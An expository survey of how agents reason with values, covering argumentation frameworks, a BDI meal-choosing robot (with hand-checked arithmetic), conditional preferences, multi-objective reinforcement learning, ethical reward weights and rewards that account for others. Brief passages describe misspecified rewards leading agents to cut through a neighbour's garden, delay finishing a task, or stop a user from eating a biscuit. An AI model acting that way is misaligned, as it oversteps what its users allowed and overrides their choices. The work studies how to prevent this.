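A BDI agent can take values into account by arguing with itself, or with another agent, about each proposed action. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2005), in *Agent Decision Making Using Argumentation About Actions*, give such arguments a standard form, which states the present circumstances, the action, the circumstances that will result, the goal these achieve and the value that the goal promotes. For example, Ana is thirsty, so the robot should boil the kettle. This will produce hot water, so the robot can bring her tea, which promotes her comfort.

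The form comes with a list of critical questions. Are the circumstances as stated? Is there another way to achieve the same goal? Does the action have a side effect that harms some other value? The logic of intention gave the robot no reason to avoid side effects such as waking Ana, but under the last question, the harm to her rest counts as an argument against boiling the kettle.

The agent now has arguments that attack each other and needs a way to decide which ones stand. In the standard theory of argumentation, an attack succeeds unless another argument defeats the attacker. Bench-Capon (2002), in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, made success depend on values as well. Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi (2019), in *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, define such a framework by four parts: a set of arguments, a relation $\rightarrow$ showing which attacks which, a set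 of values, and a function $val$ that assigns a value to each argument. An audience $P$ is a ranking of the values. For that audience:

$$x \text{ defeats } y \iff x \rightarrow y \ \text{ and } P \text{ does not rank } val(y) \text{ above } val(x)$$

An attack between two arguments with the same value therefore always succeeds. The audience accepts the largest set of arguments in which no member defeats itself or another member and, if an outside argument defeats a member, some member defeats that argument in turn.

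Atkinson and her co-authors apply this to an old moral dilemma. Hal and Carla are both diabetic. Hal has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will die without some. Carla has insulin at home, but Hal doesn't have permission to enter her house.

| Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A1: Hal should break in and take insulin, because otherwise he will die | life | |
| A2: The insulin belongs to Carla, so Hal should leave it alone | property | A1 |
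| A3: Taking it would leave Carla with none and endanger her | life | A1 |
| A4: It is only an assumption that she would have none left | truth | A3 |
| A5: Carla in fact has plenty | truth | A3 |
| A6: Hal should replace the insulin he takes | property | A2 |

Among the first five arguments, A3 fails for every audience, because audiences cannot choose the facts and so truth always ranks highest. That leaves A2's attack on A1. An audience that ranks life above property rejects this attack and concludes that Hal may take the insulin, while an audience with the opposite ranking accepts it and concludes that he may not.

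Once A6 is added, both audiences accept that Hal may take the insulin if he replaces it, because A6 has the same value as A2 and so defeats it under either ranking. Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if it survives every ranking. A robot that doesn't know how Ana ranks her values could use such arguments to look for an action she would accept under any ranking.

That search can be slow. Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider (2011), in *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation*, studied the related problem of deciding whether a given argument is accepted under at least one ranking. It is NP-hard even when no value belongs to more than two arguments, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. The problem is hard because the ranking is unknown. If the ranking of all the values is fixed and attacks among arguments with the same value don't form a loop,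 the defeats can't form a loop either, so a program can start with the undefeated arguments and work through the rest quickly.

A more serious limitation for a household robot is that a ranking of values ignores how much a goal affects each value. Atkinson and her co-authors record this as a number from −1 to 1, but the conditions for an attack use only its sign. If Ana ranks health above enjoyment, the argument that a biscuit is very slightly bad for her health will always defeat the argument that she would love one.

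The arguments can also concern whole plans. In the example that Luo, Liao and Gabbay (2022), in *Value-Based Practical Reasoning*, work through, a robot has to reach a pharmacy to buy medicine for its user and has three routes:

- Cutting through a neighbour's garden harms the neighbour's privacy.
- Taking the ordinary path and crossing the road away from the crosswalk respects privacy but harms safety.
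- Taking the ordinary path and using the crosswalk respects both, but the robot then has to step into water, which is bad for its condition.

The robot ranks safety first, then its own condition, then privacy. Each value a route promotes is an argument for it, and each value it harms is an argument against it. The robot chooses the wet route because the safety argument for it outranks the argument about water damage.

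If the robot ranked its condition above safety, no route would have an undefeated argument in its favour under the same definitions. The garden route never had one, because it promotes none of the three values. The robot would have no justified way to fetch the medicine, since getting the medicine isn't one of the values. A designer who uses this method should probably add the user's need as a value, or let the robot take the least bad route when none is justified.

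### Conditional preferences

In *Preference-Based Goal Refinement in BDI Agents*, Mohajeriparizi, Sileno and van Engers (2022) let people state preferences between outcomes directly, such as "at a French restaurant, I prefer fish to meat". Each preference holds when everything else is equal. Their agent receives the vague goal of ordering a meal and has two soups, two main courses and two wines to choose from. By default, an AgentSpeak interpreter would order the first it finds of the eight possible combinations. With the preference statements, the agent can look for a meal that has no preferred alternative.

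The main attraction of this approach is that nobody has to invent numbers, but the preference statements leave many comparisons open. Suppose Ana prefers French restaurants to Italian ones and white wine to red, in each case with everything else equal. Her best evening is at a French restaurant with white wine. If the French restaurant has run out of white, we can't tell from her statements whether she would rather drink red there or go to the Italian restaurant for white.

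A preference shows what someone would choose but not why. In *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values* (2025), Morgan and Wyner point out that someone who prefers apples to oranges may do so because of the taste, in which case taste is the more important value. An agent that knows this can make a reasonable guess about pears, which it couldn't do from the preference alone.

Some recent evidence from language models fits this distinction. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026), researchers gave web-browsing agents either a value or a preference in their instructions. Agents given a value mostly explained how an option served it, while agents given a preference reasoned more about the steps to take. However, the agents wrote this reasoning before acting, and it may not have determined their choices.

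### The meal robot

Cranefield and his co-authors represent values numerically, so that an agent can weigh a small harm against a large benefit. They start from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic types of value: security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition and conformity. Schwartz arranges these in a circle, where neighbouring values, such as conformity and security, tend to support the same choices, and values on opposite sides, such as achievement and benevolence, tend to conflict. According to the theory, people everywhere share these values but prioritise them differently, and their priorities stay fairly stable through life.

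The model applies this to a robot that chooses a meal for an elderly user. It uses four more concrete values: desire (getting the food the user wants), health, wealth and sustainability. Each value $v$ has three numbers:

- The target $T(v)$ is the level of satisfaction the user needs. It stays constant.
- The value state $S(v)$ is the current level. It falls over time if nothing promotes the value, and the robot's plans raise or lower it.
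- The salience $sal(v,g)$ is how much the value matters for the goal $g$, which here is eating.

The robot picks the plan that minimises this sum, where $S(v)$ is the level after the meal:

$$\sum_{v} sal(v,g) \times \left(\max\{T(v)-S(v),\,0\}\right)^2$$

Only shortfalls count, because the $\max$ turns any surplus into zero. Squaring makes a shortfall of 40 count four times as much as one of 20, so the robot tends to help whichever value is furthest below its target. A user who has eaten well all week will have a high health level, which makes pizza easier to justify on Friday even though the health target hasn't changed.

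The designer labels the plans in the goal-plan tree with their effects on the four values. Adding up the labels along each path gives:

| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza from a local company | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 |
| Pizza from a multinational | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 |
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 |

The first row contains fractions because the program averages the scores for good and bad weather, each of which has a 50% chance. Eating pizza lowers health by 5 points. If the weather is good, the user walks to the local company, which adds 4 points of health and 10 of sustainability. If it is bad, the user drives, which adds 7 points of sustainability and none of health.

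The robot has to consider the whole tree because the effects appear at different stages. It chooses the food first, and at that point the labels cover only desire, so pizza looks best. The costs appear when the robot obtains the food, and the effects on health when the user eats it. The program therefore translates the tree into constraints: the robot must choose exactly one plan for each goal, a plan's effect is the sum of the effects of its steps, and a goal's effect is that of the chosen plan. A standard solver finds the best path, and the agent, which runs in Jason, follows it. This gives the agent some of the lookahead that the basic BDI interpreter lacks.

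### Checking the example

In the main example of Cranefield and colleagues, all targets are 100, all saliences are equal, and the user starts with desire at 110, health at 50, wealth at 80 and sustainability at 20. With each salience set to 1, the formula gives:

| Meal | Levels afterwards | Sum of squared shortfalls |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen meal | 120, 60, 73, 35 | $40^2 + 27^2 + 65^2 = 6{,}554$ |
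| Toast | 115, 40, 79, 40 | $60^2 + 21^2 + 60^2 = 7{,}641$ |
| Local pizza | 130, 47, 60, 28.5 | $53^2 + 40^2 + 71.5^2 = 9{,}521.25$ |
| Multinational's pizza | 130, 45, 70, 15 | $55^2 + 30^2 + 85^2 = 11{,}150$ |

The lowest sum is best, so the robot should serve the frozen meal, but Cranefield and his co-authors report that their solver chose the local pizza. The printed figures and formula therefore can't both be the ones the solver used.

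Different saliences wouldn't remove the disagreement, because the frozen meal is better than the local pizza for health, wealth and sustainability. The pizza is better only for desire, which is already above its target, so the extra points don't count. The pizza also scores worse than skipping the meal, which would leave the sum at 9,300. The starting levels may contain a misprint, or the program that produced the example may have an error.

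The formula does select the local pizza from other starting points. Suppose desire is at 0, health and wealth are at 120 and sustainability is at 90. The local pizza then scores 6,402.25, the multinational's pizza 6,625, the frozen meal 8,100 and toast 9,025. This user badly wants pizza and has health and wealth to spare, so the small shortfall in sustainability determines the choice between the two companies.

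Another of the paper's examples omits a condition. Cranefield and his co-authors say that if wealth is somewhat more important than the other values and sustainability doesn't matter at all, the multinational's pizza wins because it is cheap. It is cheaper than the local pizza, but the frozen meal is cheaper still. The multinational's pizza beats the frozen meal only on desire, so it can win only if the user's wish for pizza outweighs both health and the extra cost. The other two examples, a frozen meal when all four values are equally pressing and toast when money overrides everything, agree with the formula. With every value at 50, for instance, the frozen meal scores 7,674 and toast comes second with 9,126.

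None of this undermines the method, since the formula can be right even if the example is wrong. But it is a little worrying that the error went uncorrected in a problem with four meals, where anyone can check the answer by hand. A wrong number would be much harder to notice in a household robot with hundreds of plans.

### Who sets the numbers

The meal tree contains 18 hand-written effects on values. The designer also has to supply four targets, four starting levels and four saliences, so a choice between four meals requires 30 numbers in addition to the chance of rain.

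The result can depend heavily on one of these numbers. In the case where the local pizza wins, the frozen meal adds 10 points of desire. If it added 20, it would score 6,400 and narrowly beat the pizza. These points reflect how much the user likes frozen food compared with pizza, which is a designer's guess. Some value states are also hard to measure. Cranefield and his co-authors suggest approximating wealth by the amount of money someone has, but there is no similar figure for how well someone's desires have been satisfied lately.

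Several researchers have proposed methods that save the designer from labelling every plan. Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez (2025), in *On the Quest for an NLP-Driven Framework for Value-Based Decision-Making*, train a model to detect which values a written description of an action involves. In *Bridging Values and Behavior* (2026), a language model compares the estimated value gains of several proposed plans and picks the one with the best balance of gain, cost and feasibility. However, a model's estimates can also be wrong, and they are harder to trace than numbers the designer wrote in a file.

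The agent can also ask the user. Dann, Thangarajah and Li (2023), in *Feedback-Guided Intention Scheduling for BDI Agents*, argue that people find it hard to write down their preferences in advance but easy to compare two outcomes. Their scheduler might show someone two mornings of housework. In one, the robot finishes the dishes by 9:30 and the vacuuming by 10:30. In the other, it finishes the vacuuming by 9:45 and the dishes by 10:15. Someone who needs clean dishes for breakfast will choose the first, and someone who wants everything done soon will choose the second. A neural network learns a score $r$ from these answers, assuming that the user prefers outcome $k$ to outcome $l$ with probability:

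$$P(k \succ l) = \frac{e^{r(k)}}{e^{r(k)} + e^{r(l)}}$$

Study participants strongly preferred the resulting schedules after only a limited number of comparisons. But the network learns one overall score for each outcome, so it has the same drawback as the travel agent's scores. It can predict that Ana wants the dishes done first without representing why.

The meal robot has the reasons but does not learn. Someone types in the user's values, and the robot never updates them. If Ana sends back the frozen meal three evenings in a row, the robot will not lower its estimate of how much she cares about health. The model shows how a BDI agent can act on another person's values once it has them, but not how to infer them from that person's choices.

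### Whether one value can pay for another

In the meal model, a large enough gain in one value can make up for a loss in another. That seems fine for money and enjoyment, but less so for privacy. Suppose privacy were a fifth value with a target of 100, and the robot had raised its level to 130 by respecting Ana's privacy for a month. A plan in which the robot reads her letters and lowers privacy by 30 would then carry no penalty, because the level would still meet the target.

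The model also ignores risk, because it averages the effects of the weather before squaring the shortfalls. If it treated medical risks the same way, a plan with an equal chance of raising or lowering Ana's health by 40 would count the same as a plan that didn't affect her health at all.

*Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek, 2024) uses a stricter rule, under which an agent accepts an outcome only if it meets the agent's threshold for every value. A high score on one value therefore can't compensate for a low score on another. Values the agent cares about more have higher thresholds.

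We can apply a version of this rule to the meal example, using the printed starting levels. If every value must be at 30 or more after the meal, the frozen meal and toast pass, and both pizzas fail on sustainability. The rule doesn't choose between the two that pass. If the minimum is 50, no meal passes, because sustainability starts at 20 and no meal raises it by more than 20. In *Values, Preferences, and the Root of Moral Conflict*, Morgan and Wyner (2026) describe situations like this, in which no single action respects all of an agent's values, as moral conflict. An agent that uses thresholds needs another rule for choosing an action in such cases.

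The two approaches work better together. A designer could set minimums for the few values the robot should never trade away, such as safety and privacy, and then use the weighted sum to choose among the remaining plans.

Schwartz's circle has little influence on the choice of meal, because the sum treats each value separately and doesn't account for which values oppose each other. Cranefield and his co-authors ask the designer to choose labels and saliences so that opposing values are not both important at once. This makes the model simpler, but people sometimes care strongly about two things that conflict, and they might most want help with those decisions.

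### Speed and explanations

The solver solved the meal problem in 0.23 seconds on an ordinary processor, using 194 variables and 370 constraints. That is fast enough for this problem, but Cranefield and his co-authors left open how well the method scales to larger plan trees. The program generates the constraints before the agent starts, so the agent can't add or change plans while it is running.

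There is better evidence that values help an agent explain itself. In *Why Bad Coffee?* (2022), Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues consider an agent that can get coffee from a kitchen, an office or a shop. The agent labels each option with its quality, price and distance, and uses these labels to explain its choice. In a survey, 109 people ranked five explanations. They preferred those that compared the options, such as "This coffee is better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop", to those that gave only beliefs or only beliefs and a goal. In a second survey, including such comparisons was the factor most strongly linked to a high ranking.

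The surveys measured which explanations people liked, not whether they helped anyone predict the agent's behavior. The labels also describe coffee rather than lasting values like health or fairness. Still, an agent that chooses plans by their effects on values already has the information needed for this kind of explanation, while an agent that follows a fixed plan order can only report that order.

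### What the systematic review found

Morgan and Wyner's 2025 review covers 57 articles on value-based reasoning published since 2000, many of them from the last few years. Most articles that define "value" describe values as "abstract principles that guide behaviour", but many use the word without defining it. Many others cite Schwartz's theory but use only some of his ten values, which loses the relations between them. The review mentions two recent models that use all ten and let each value's influence depend on the values related to it.

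Most of the work represents values explicitly. Morgan and Wyner list 36 articles that treat values as objects that actions can promote or demote and that agents can often rank. Twelve use functions that score a state or an action, and four leave the values implicit in how the system behaves. A few articles appear in more than one group. Argumentation is especially common when several parties are involved, and 16 of the articles discuss dialogues.

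The most common limitation is that comparing the effects of many actions on many values may take too much computation for an agent that has to act in real time, although Morgan and Wyner note that some of the researchers only wanted to study the logic of such decisions. The second is that researchers have rarely shown that their methods work beyond the examples they chose. Morgan and Wyner call for more realistic dilemmas and data on which to compare the methods. Their review doesn't cover all the work on BDI agents, since it leaves out the meal robot, but the same criticism applies to the robot.

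The review also finds that the relation between values and goals is often unclear. Some agents have no explicit goal and choose whichever action best promotes their values at each step. One example is the puzzle of a farmer who has to take a dog, a chicken and some seeds across a river. In the usual solution, the farmer brings the chicken back once, and an agent that judges each crossing separately could easily reject that as a step backwards. A BDI agent has an advantage because it keeps the goal of getting everything across and can use values to choose among the plans that achieve it.

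## Adding values and concern for others to a reward function

The meal robot chooses among plans that a designer has already labelled with their effects on values. A reinforcement learner has no such plans, so its designer has to express values through the reward. The obvious way is to add everything into one number, for instance 10 for delivering Ana's medicine and −4 for cutting through the neighbour's garden on the way. But the designer then has to decide how much privacy is worth relative to a quick delivery before seeing how the robot behaves as a result. And if the robot behaves badly, its total reward doesn't show which value it went against.

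### One reward for each value

A multi-objective MDP replaces the single reward with a vector $\vec R = (R_1, \dots, R_n)$, with one component for each objective, such as speed or privacy. Each policy $\pi$ then has a vector of expected returns, $(J_1(\pi), \dots, J_n(\pi))$.

Usually no policy is best on every component of a reward vector. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a critique of current ways of training ethical agents, uses such a vector to keep the trade-offs explicit and gives the standard way of comparing policies, Pareto dominance. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every component and better on at least one. A policy with returns (7, 2) dominates one with (5, 0), but neither (7, 2) nor (6, 3) dominates the other. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto front.

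Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir (2025), in *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, let people choose from this front. In their example, a fire service with several values, such as professionalism and teamwork, wants a protocol for difficult situations. A program scores how well each action agrees with each value and computes the whole front, and the service then picks the protocol it prefers. The method assumes only that more of each value is better. However, someone has to choose, and with many values there may be very many protocols to compare.

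### Combining the rewards

A robot that has to choose by itself needs a rule for combining the components. Suppose it could treat Ana in three ways, with these returns:

| Policy | Health | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Do everything for her | 10 | 0 |
| Leave her to manage | 0 | 10 |
| Help only when she struggles | 4 | 4 |

The most common rule is a weighted sum, $\sum_i w_i J_i(\pi)$. It turns the vector back into a single reward, so ordinary Q-learning works. It also assumes that a point of independence is always worth the same amount of health. In this example, no choice of weights selects the third policy. If the weights add up to 1, one of the extreme policies always scores at least 5, while the third scores 4. A robot that tossed a coin each morning to choose between the two extremes would average 5 on both values and so dominate the third policy, even though Ana would lose either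 her health care or her independence every day.

A lexicographic rule ranks the values instead. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines it with a tolerance $\epsilon_i$ for each value. Starting from the set $\Pi_0$ of all policies, the agent repeatedly narrows it down:

$$\Pi_i = \{\pi \in \Pi_{i-1} : \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_{i-1}} J_i(\pi') - J_i(\pi) \le \epsilon_i\}$$

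If health comes first with a tolerance of 0, the robot does everything for Ana, and her independence never affects the choice. With a tolerance of 6, the third policy is close enough to the best on health to remain an option, and it is then chosen because it does best on independence. Using this rule without tolerances means assuming that no gain in a lower-ranked value can make up for even a tiny loss in a higher-ranked one.

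A designer can also set constraints, such as a minimum of 3 for each value, which only the third policy meets. These constraints are the reinforcement learning version of the thresholds described earlier for BDI agents, and they have the same weakness, since sometimes no policy meets them all. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes a similar approach for language models, where each response receives a vector of rewards and training aims to keep safety above a mandatory threshold.

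Rankings and thresholds are harder to learn than weighted sums. Q-learning relies on the Bellman equation, which builds the Q-value of an action from the best Q-value in the next state. Tercan and Prabhu (2024) point out in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* that the equation doesn't apply when objectives have thresholds and a ranking. One reason is that whether another risk is acceptable depends on the risks the robot has already taken, which the state may not record. Earlier algorithms were therefore heuristics without guarantees, and some never reached the goal. Tercan and Prabhu propose fixes and a new method that avoids the equation.

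All these rules can also be too rigid. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025) describes a self-driving car that should put punctuality above saving fuel when its passenger has an important meeting, but perhaps not on a leisure trip. Safety may always come before comfort, but other priorities depend on the situation. Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) maintain a probability distribution over the weights, which lets them tune one agent to different preferences without computing a separate policy for each.

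### How large an ethical weight has to be

With a weighted sum, a robot will break an ethical requirement whenever the reward for doing so is large enough. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, show how to find a weight that prevents this. They use three rewards. $R_0$ is for the agent's own task, $R_N$ penalises violations of norms, and $R_E$ rewards praiseworthy actions. A policy is ethical if it achieves the highest possible return on both $R_N$ and $R_E$. It is ethical-optimal if it also does best on $R_0$ among the ethical policies. The agent then learns from a single reward:

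$$R = R_0 + w_E\,(R_N + R_E)$$

The problem is to choose $w_E$ so that every optimal policy is ethical-optimal. Suppose the robot has two routes to the pharmacy. The shortcut through the garden earns 10 for the task and has an ethical score of 0, while the proper route earns 7 and has an ethical score of 1. The robot prefers the proper route if

$$7 + w_E \times 1 > 10 + w_E \times 0, \quad \text{so} \quad w_E > 3.$$

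At a weight of exactly 3, the routes tie, and the robot might still learn the shortcut. In general, the weight must exceed the task reward the robot gives up divided by the ethical score it gains.

The proof that such a weight exists applies the same reasoning to every policy. An ethical policy has a higher ethical return than any unethical one, so a large enough weight makes the unethical policy worse. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so one of the unethical policies requires the largest weight, and any weight above that rules them all out. The proof assumes that at least one ethical policy exists. If the robot can't avoid breaking one norm without breaking another, there may be no policy that is best on both ethical rewards, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

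To find the weight, the algorithm first computes the policies that are optimal for some positive $w_E$. It picks those with the highest ethical return, then solves a set of inequalities to find how large $w_E$ must be for them to beat the rest.

Policies that are almost ethical can greatly increase the weight needed. Suppose a third route crosses only a corner of the garden, with a reward of 9.5 and an ethical score of 0.9. A weight of 4 is enough to rule out the full shortcut, but the robot would cut the corner, which scores 13.1 against 11 for the proper route. To prevent this, the weight must exceed $(9.5 - 7)/(1 - 0.9) = 25$.

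Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested the method on a small grid called the Public Civility Game. Garbage blocks an agent's way to its destination, and the agent can throw it at another agent or push it to a bin. The agent earns 20 at its destination and loses 1 at every other step. It also loses 10 for throwing garbage at the other agent and gains 10 for binning it, both multiplied by $w_E$. Three policies are optimal for some weight:

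| Policy | Task return | Norm return | Praise return | Optimal when $w_E$ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | 0 to 0.24 |
| Avoid hitting the other agent but don't use the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Put the garbage in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.7 or more |

With a weight of 0.71, an ordinary Q-learning agent learned to use the bin. With the weight in the middle row, the agent stopped throwing garbage, so a designer might wrongly think that weight was already high enough.

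### Several values, and what the guarantee covers

In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023) extend the method to a ranked set of values. They treat the agent's own task as the value of achievement and never let it rank first. They also prove that, for any lexicographic order in a finite multi-objective MDP, some set of positive weights gives the same result. A designer can therefore specify a strict ranking and still train the agent with ordinary Q-learning.

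Their example is a car that has to reach a destination without hitting pedestrians or driving over bumps. It ranks safety above comfort and comfort above achievement. The algorithm weights achievement at 1 and the other two values at 0.75 and 0.55, so the lowest-ranked value gets the largest weight. The weights don't measure importance because they are only as large as they need to be, given that hitting a pedestrian and driving over a bump each carry a penalty of 10 before weighting. The car learned to avoid both, and its return for achievement fell from 10 to 6.

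The algorithm slows down as the number of values grows. On test grids with seven positions along each dimension, it took about 6 seconds for four values, 49 seconds for five, 12 minutes for six and almost five hours for seven. This is partly because each extra value adds a dimension to the test grid, which multiplies the number of states by seven. Still, handling all ten of Schwartz's values this way would be difficult.

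*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023) extends the method to groups of agents that learn together. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) develops the version for several values and shows that the car's behaviour changes with the order of the values.

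The guarantee holds only for the environment used to compute the weight. Suppose the designer sets the weight in the two-route example to 3.01, and the pharmacy then shortens its opening hours, so the shortcut becomes worth 15. When the robot is retrained with the same weight, the shortcut scores 15 and the proper route scores 10.01. The designer could choose a much larger weight to be safe, but would still need to know roughly how much the robot could ever gain by misbehaving.

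The method also takes the ethical scores as given. One way to produce them is to use arguments about values, as discussed in the previous section. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a system called AJAR, in which judging agents use argumentation to assess a learner's actions and produce its rewards. But if the scores are wrong, giving them more weight makes the agent follow the wrong scores more closely.

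### Rewards for fair shares

In the Public Civility Game, the agent learns not to throw garbage at its neighbour, but its reward does not include the neighbour's wishes. Other methods base part of an agent's reward on how well others are doing.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, borrowed a formula from behavioural economics. If $r_1, \dots, r_N$ are the rewards of $N$ agents, agent $i$ tries to maximise:

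$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta_i}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0)$$

The $\alpha$ term penalizes an agent for having less than others, which resembles envy, and the $\beta$ term penalizes it for having more, which resembles guilt. Suppose one agent has gathered 10 apples, each worth 1 reward, and four others have gathered 2 each. With $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the values that gave the strongest results, the rich agent scores 9.6 and the poor ones score −8. If agents can fine each other, and a fine takes 1 reward from the sender and 50 from the target, a poor agent that fines the rich one raises its own score to about −3.3. A selfish agent would lose 1 reward by sending the fine and gain nothing.

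Agents rarely collect apples at the same moment, so Hughes and colleagues compared running totals in which older rewards count for less over time. They tested groups of five agents in two games, both of which allow fines. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, and they never grow back in an area that the agents have stripped bare.

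Ordinary learners did badly in both games. Agents that felt guilt solved Cleanup, with two of the five consistently doing the cleaning, but guilt helped only a little in Harvest. Envy did not help in Cleanup, but in Harvest a single envious agent could keep the apples growing by fining the others when they took too many. The group lost a large share of its reward to these fines. Guilt avoids that loss, but guilty agents are easy to exploit, so most of the group has to feel guilt for it to work.

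When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefit disappeared. This suggests that the formula works partly by giving agents an early signal of the harm that greed will do later.

### Choosing how much others should get

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, used social value orientation, a psychological measure of how people like rewards to be shared between themselves and others. They represent a split as an angle:

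$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{\text{average reward of the others}}{\text{own reward}}\right) \qquad U_i = r_i - w\,|\theta_i^{\text{SVO}} - \theta|$$

Each agent has a preferred angle, $\theta_i^{\text{SVO}}$, and is penalized for any difference between this angle and the actual one. A selfish agent prefers 0°, an agent that wants equal shares prefers 45°, and a pure altruist prefers 90°. If an agent gets a reward of 3 and the others average 1, the actual angle is about 18°. An agent that prefers 45° can then move closer to its target either by helping the others get more or by taking less itself.

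McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, which played Cleanup and a version of Harvest in groups of five. In some populations all the agents had the same preferred angle, and in others the angles varied around an average. These were the average total returns, with equality in brackets, where 1 means equal shares:

| Population | Harvest | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
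| All 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| All 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Varied, average 45° | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| Varied, average 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

The pure altruists produced a lot of apples but shared them very unequally. Most of them worked for the benefit of others, which left a few to specialise in collecting the apples.

McKee and colleagues conclude that diverse populations develop better all-round policies, and the median agent did earn more in them. But the most successful diverse populations averaged 75°, and no uniform population was tested at that angle. At 45°, where the table allows a direct comparison, diversity made little difference to returns. Some of the advantage may therefore come from agents being mostly but not entirely altruistic, rather than from diversity.

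An angle also doesn't depend on the size of the rewards, so one apple each and a hundred apples each count as the same split. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) uses another version for agents that cooperate with people. This version projects the rewards onto the agent's preferred direction.

### Leaving others able to reach their goals

Fair shares are a poor guide to helping Ana make tea, because she and the robot aren't collecting the same thing. What matters to her is whether she can still do what she wants after the robot has finished. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add this to the reward. While the robot is working, it receives its own reward $r_1$ multiplied by $\alpha_1$. When it finishes in state $s'$, it receives:

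$$\alpha_1 r_1 + \gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\,V(s')$$

Here $V(s')$ is the return that someone else can expect from $s'$ onwards, and $P(V)$ is the probability that $V$ correctly describes their prospects. The two "caring coefficients", $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, set how much the robot weighs itself and others. The robot doesn't need to know how many others there are or what actions they can take.

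Suppose the robot can finish by putting the kettle on a high shelf, for a total return of −10, or by leaving it within Ana's reach, for −13. Ana's expected return is −20 in the first case and −12 in the second. Ignoring discounting, and with both coefficients at 1, the high shelf scores −30 and the low one −25, so the robot leaves the kettle within reach. If $\alpha_2$ is only 0.25, the scores are −15 and −16, and the robot puts the kettle on the high shelf. It leaves the kettle within reach only if $\alpha_2$ is above 3/8, which, as with the ethical weight, is the extra effort divided by the benefit to Ana.

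The designer can adjust the formula in several ways:

- Using the lowest possible $V$ instead of the average guards against rare disasters, but one very unlikely possibility can then determine what the robot does.
- Replacing $V(s')$ with $\min(V(s'), V(s_0))$, where $s_0$ is the starting state, penalises harm but gives no credit for improvements. This may suit Ana, who likes doing things for herself.
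- Giving each person a separate coefficient lets the robot favour some people, or attend to whoever is worst off.

Another version covers people who act at the same time as the robot. A robot that carries a tool around all day would then lose reward whenever someone else needed the tool.

With the basic formula, a robot can also put off finishing, because it receives the penalty for a bad final state only at the end. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that an optimal robot will finish if every step incurs a penalty, it doesn't discount the future and finishing is always possible. In their experiments on a grid where agents share tools and a single factory key, changing the coefficients produced behaviour that ranged from self-centred to selfless.

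Earlier work tried to prevent harm by penalising side effects in general. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows that some of these penalties give an agent a reason to prevent every irreversible change, including those that others make. A robot with such a penalty might stop Ana from eating a biscuit. Krakovna and colleagues found a penalty that avoided this problem in their tests, but it still measures changes to the world without accounting for whether anyone minds them.

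### Kind behaviour without anyone else's goals

An agent trained with these rewards can behave kindly without representing what anyone wants. Hughes and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a method that doesn't require agents to model each other's behaviour is easier to use with large groups. A guilty agent in Cleanup needs only the running totals of everyone's rewards. In a separate test, envious agents pressed a button that removed another player's apples, although they gained none themselves. The formula rewards making shares more equal, even by destroying someone's apples.

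One convincing reply is that only behaviour matters as long as Ana's goals stay as they were in training. The designer has already taken those goals into account, so if she finds the kettle within reach, she has little reason to care what the robot represents. But suppose her young grandson comes to stay, and she now wants the kettle out of reach. The robot will keep leaving it on the low shelf until someone changes the reward and trains it again. A robot that represented her goal separately could change its behaviour as soon as it learned of her new goal.

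So the difference shows up in behaviour only when another person's goals change and the rest of the situation doesn't (discussed further in the section on testing). The apple games don't include such a change, since every player always earns reward from apples. The agents' neural networks may have learned to predict what other players would do, but we can't tell from measurements of apples, fines and cleaning.

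The considerate agent comes closest to representing others' goals, because $P(V)$ covers different things that Ana might want. However, the designer supplies these possibilities before training, and watching Ana doesn't change them. A goal-conditioned policy could take her current goal as an input, but something would first have to identify that goal.

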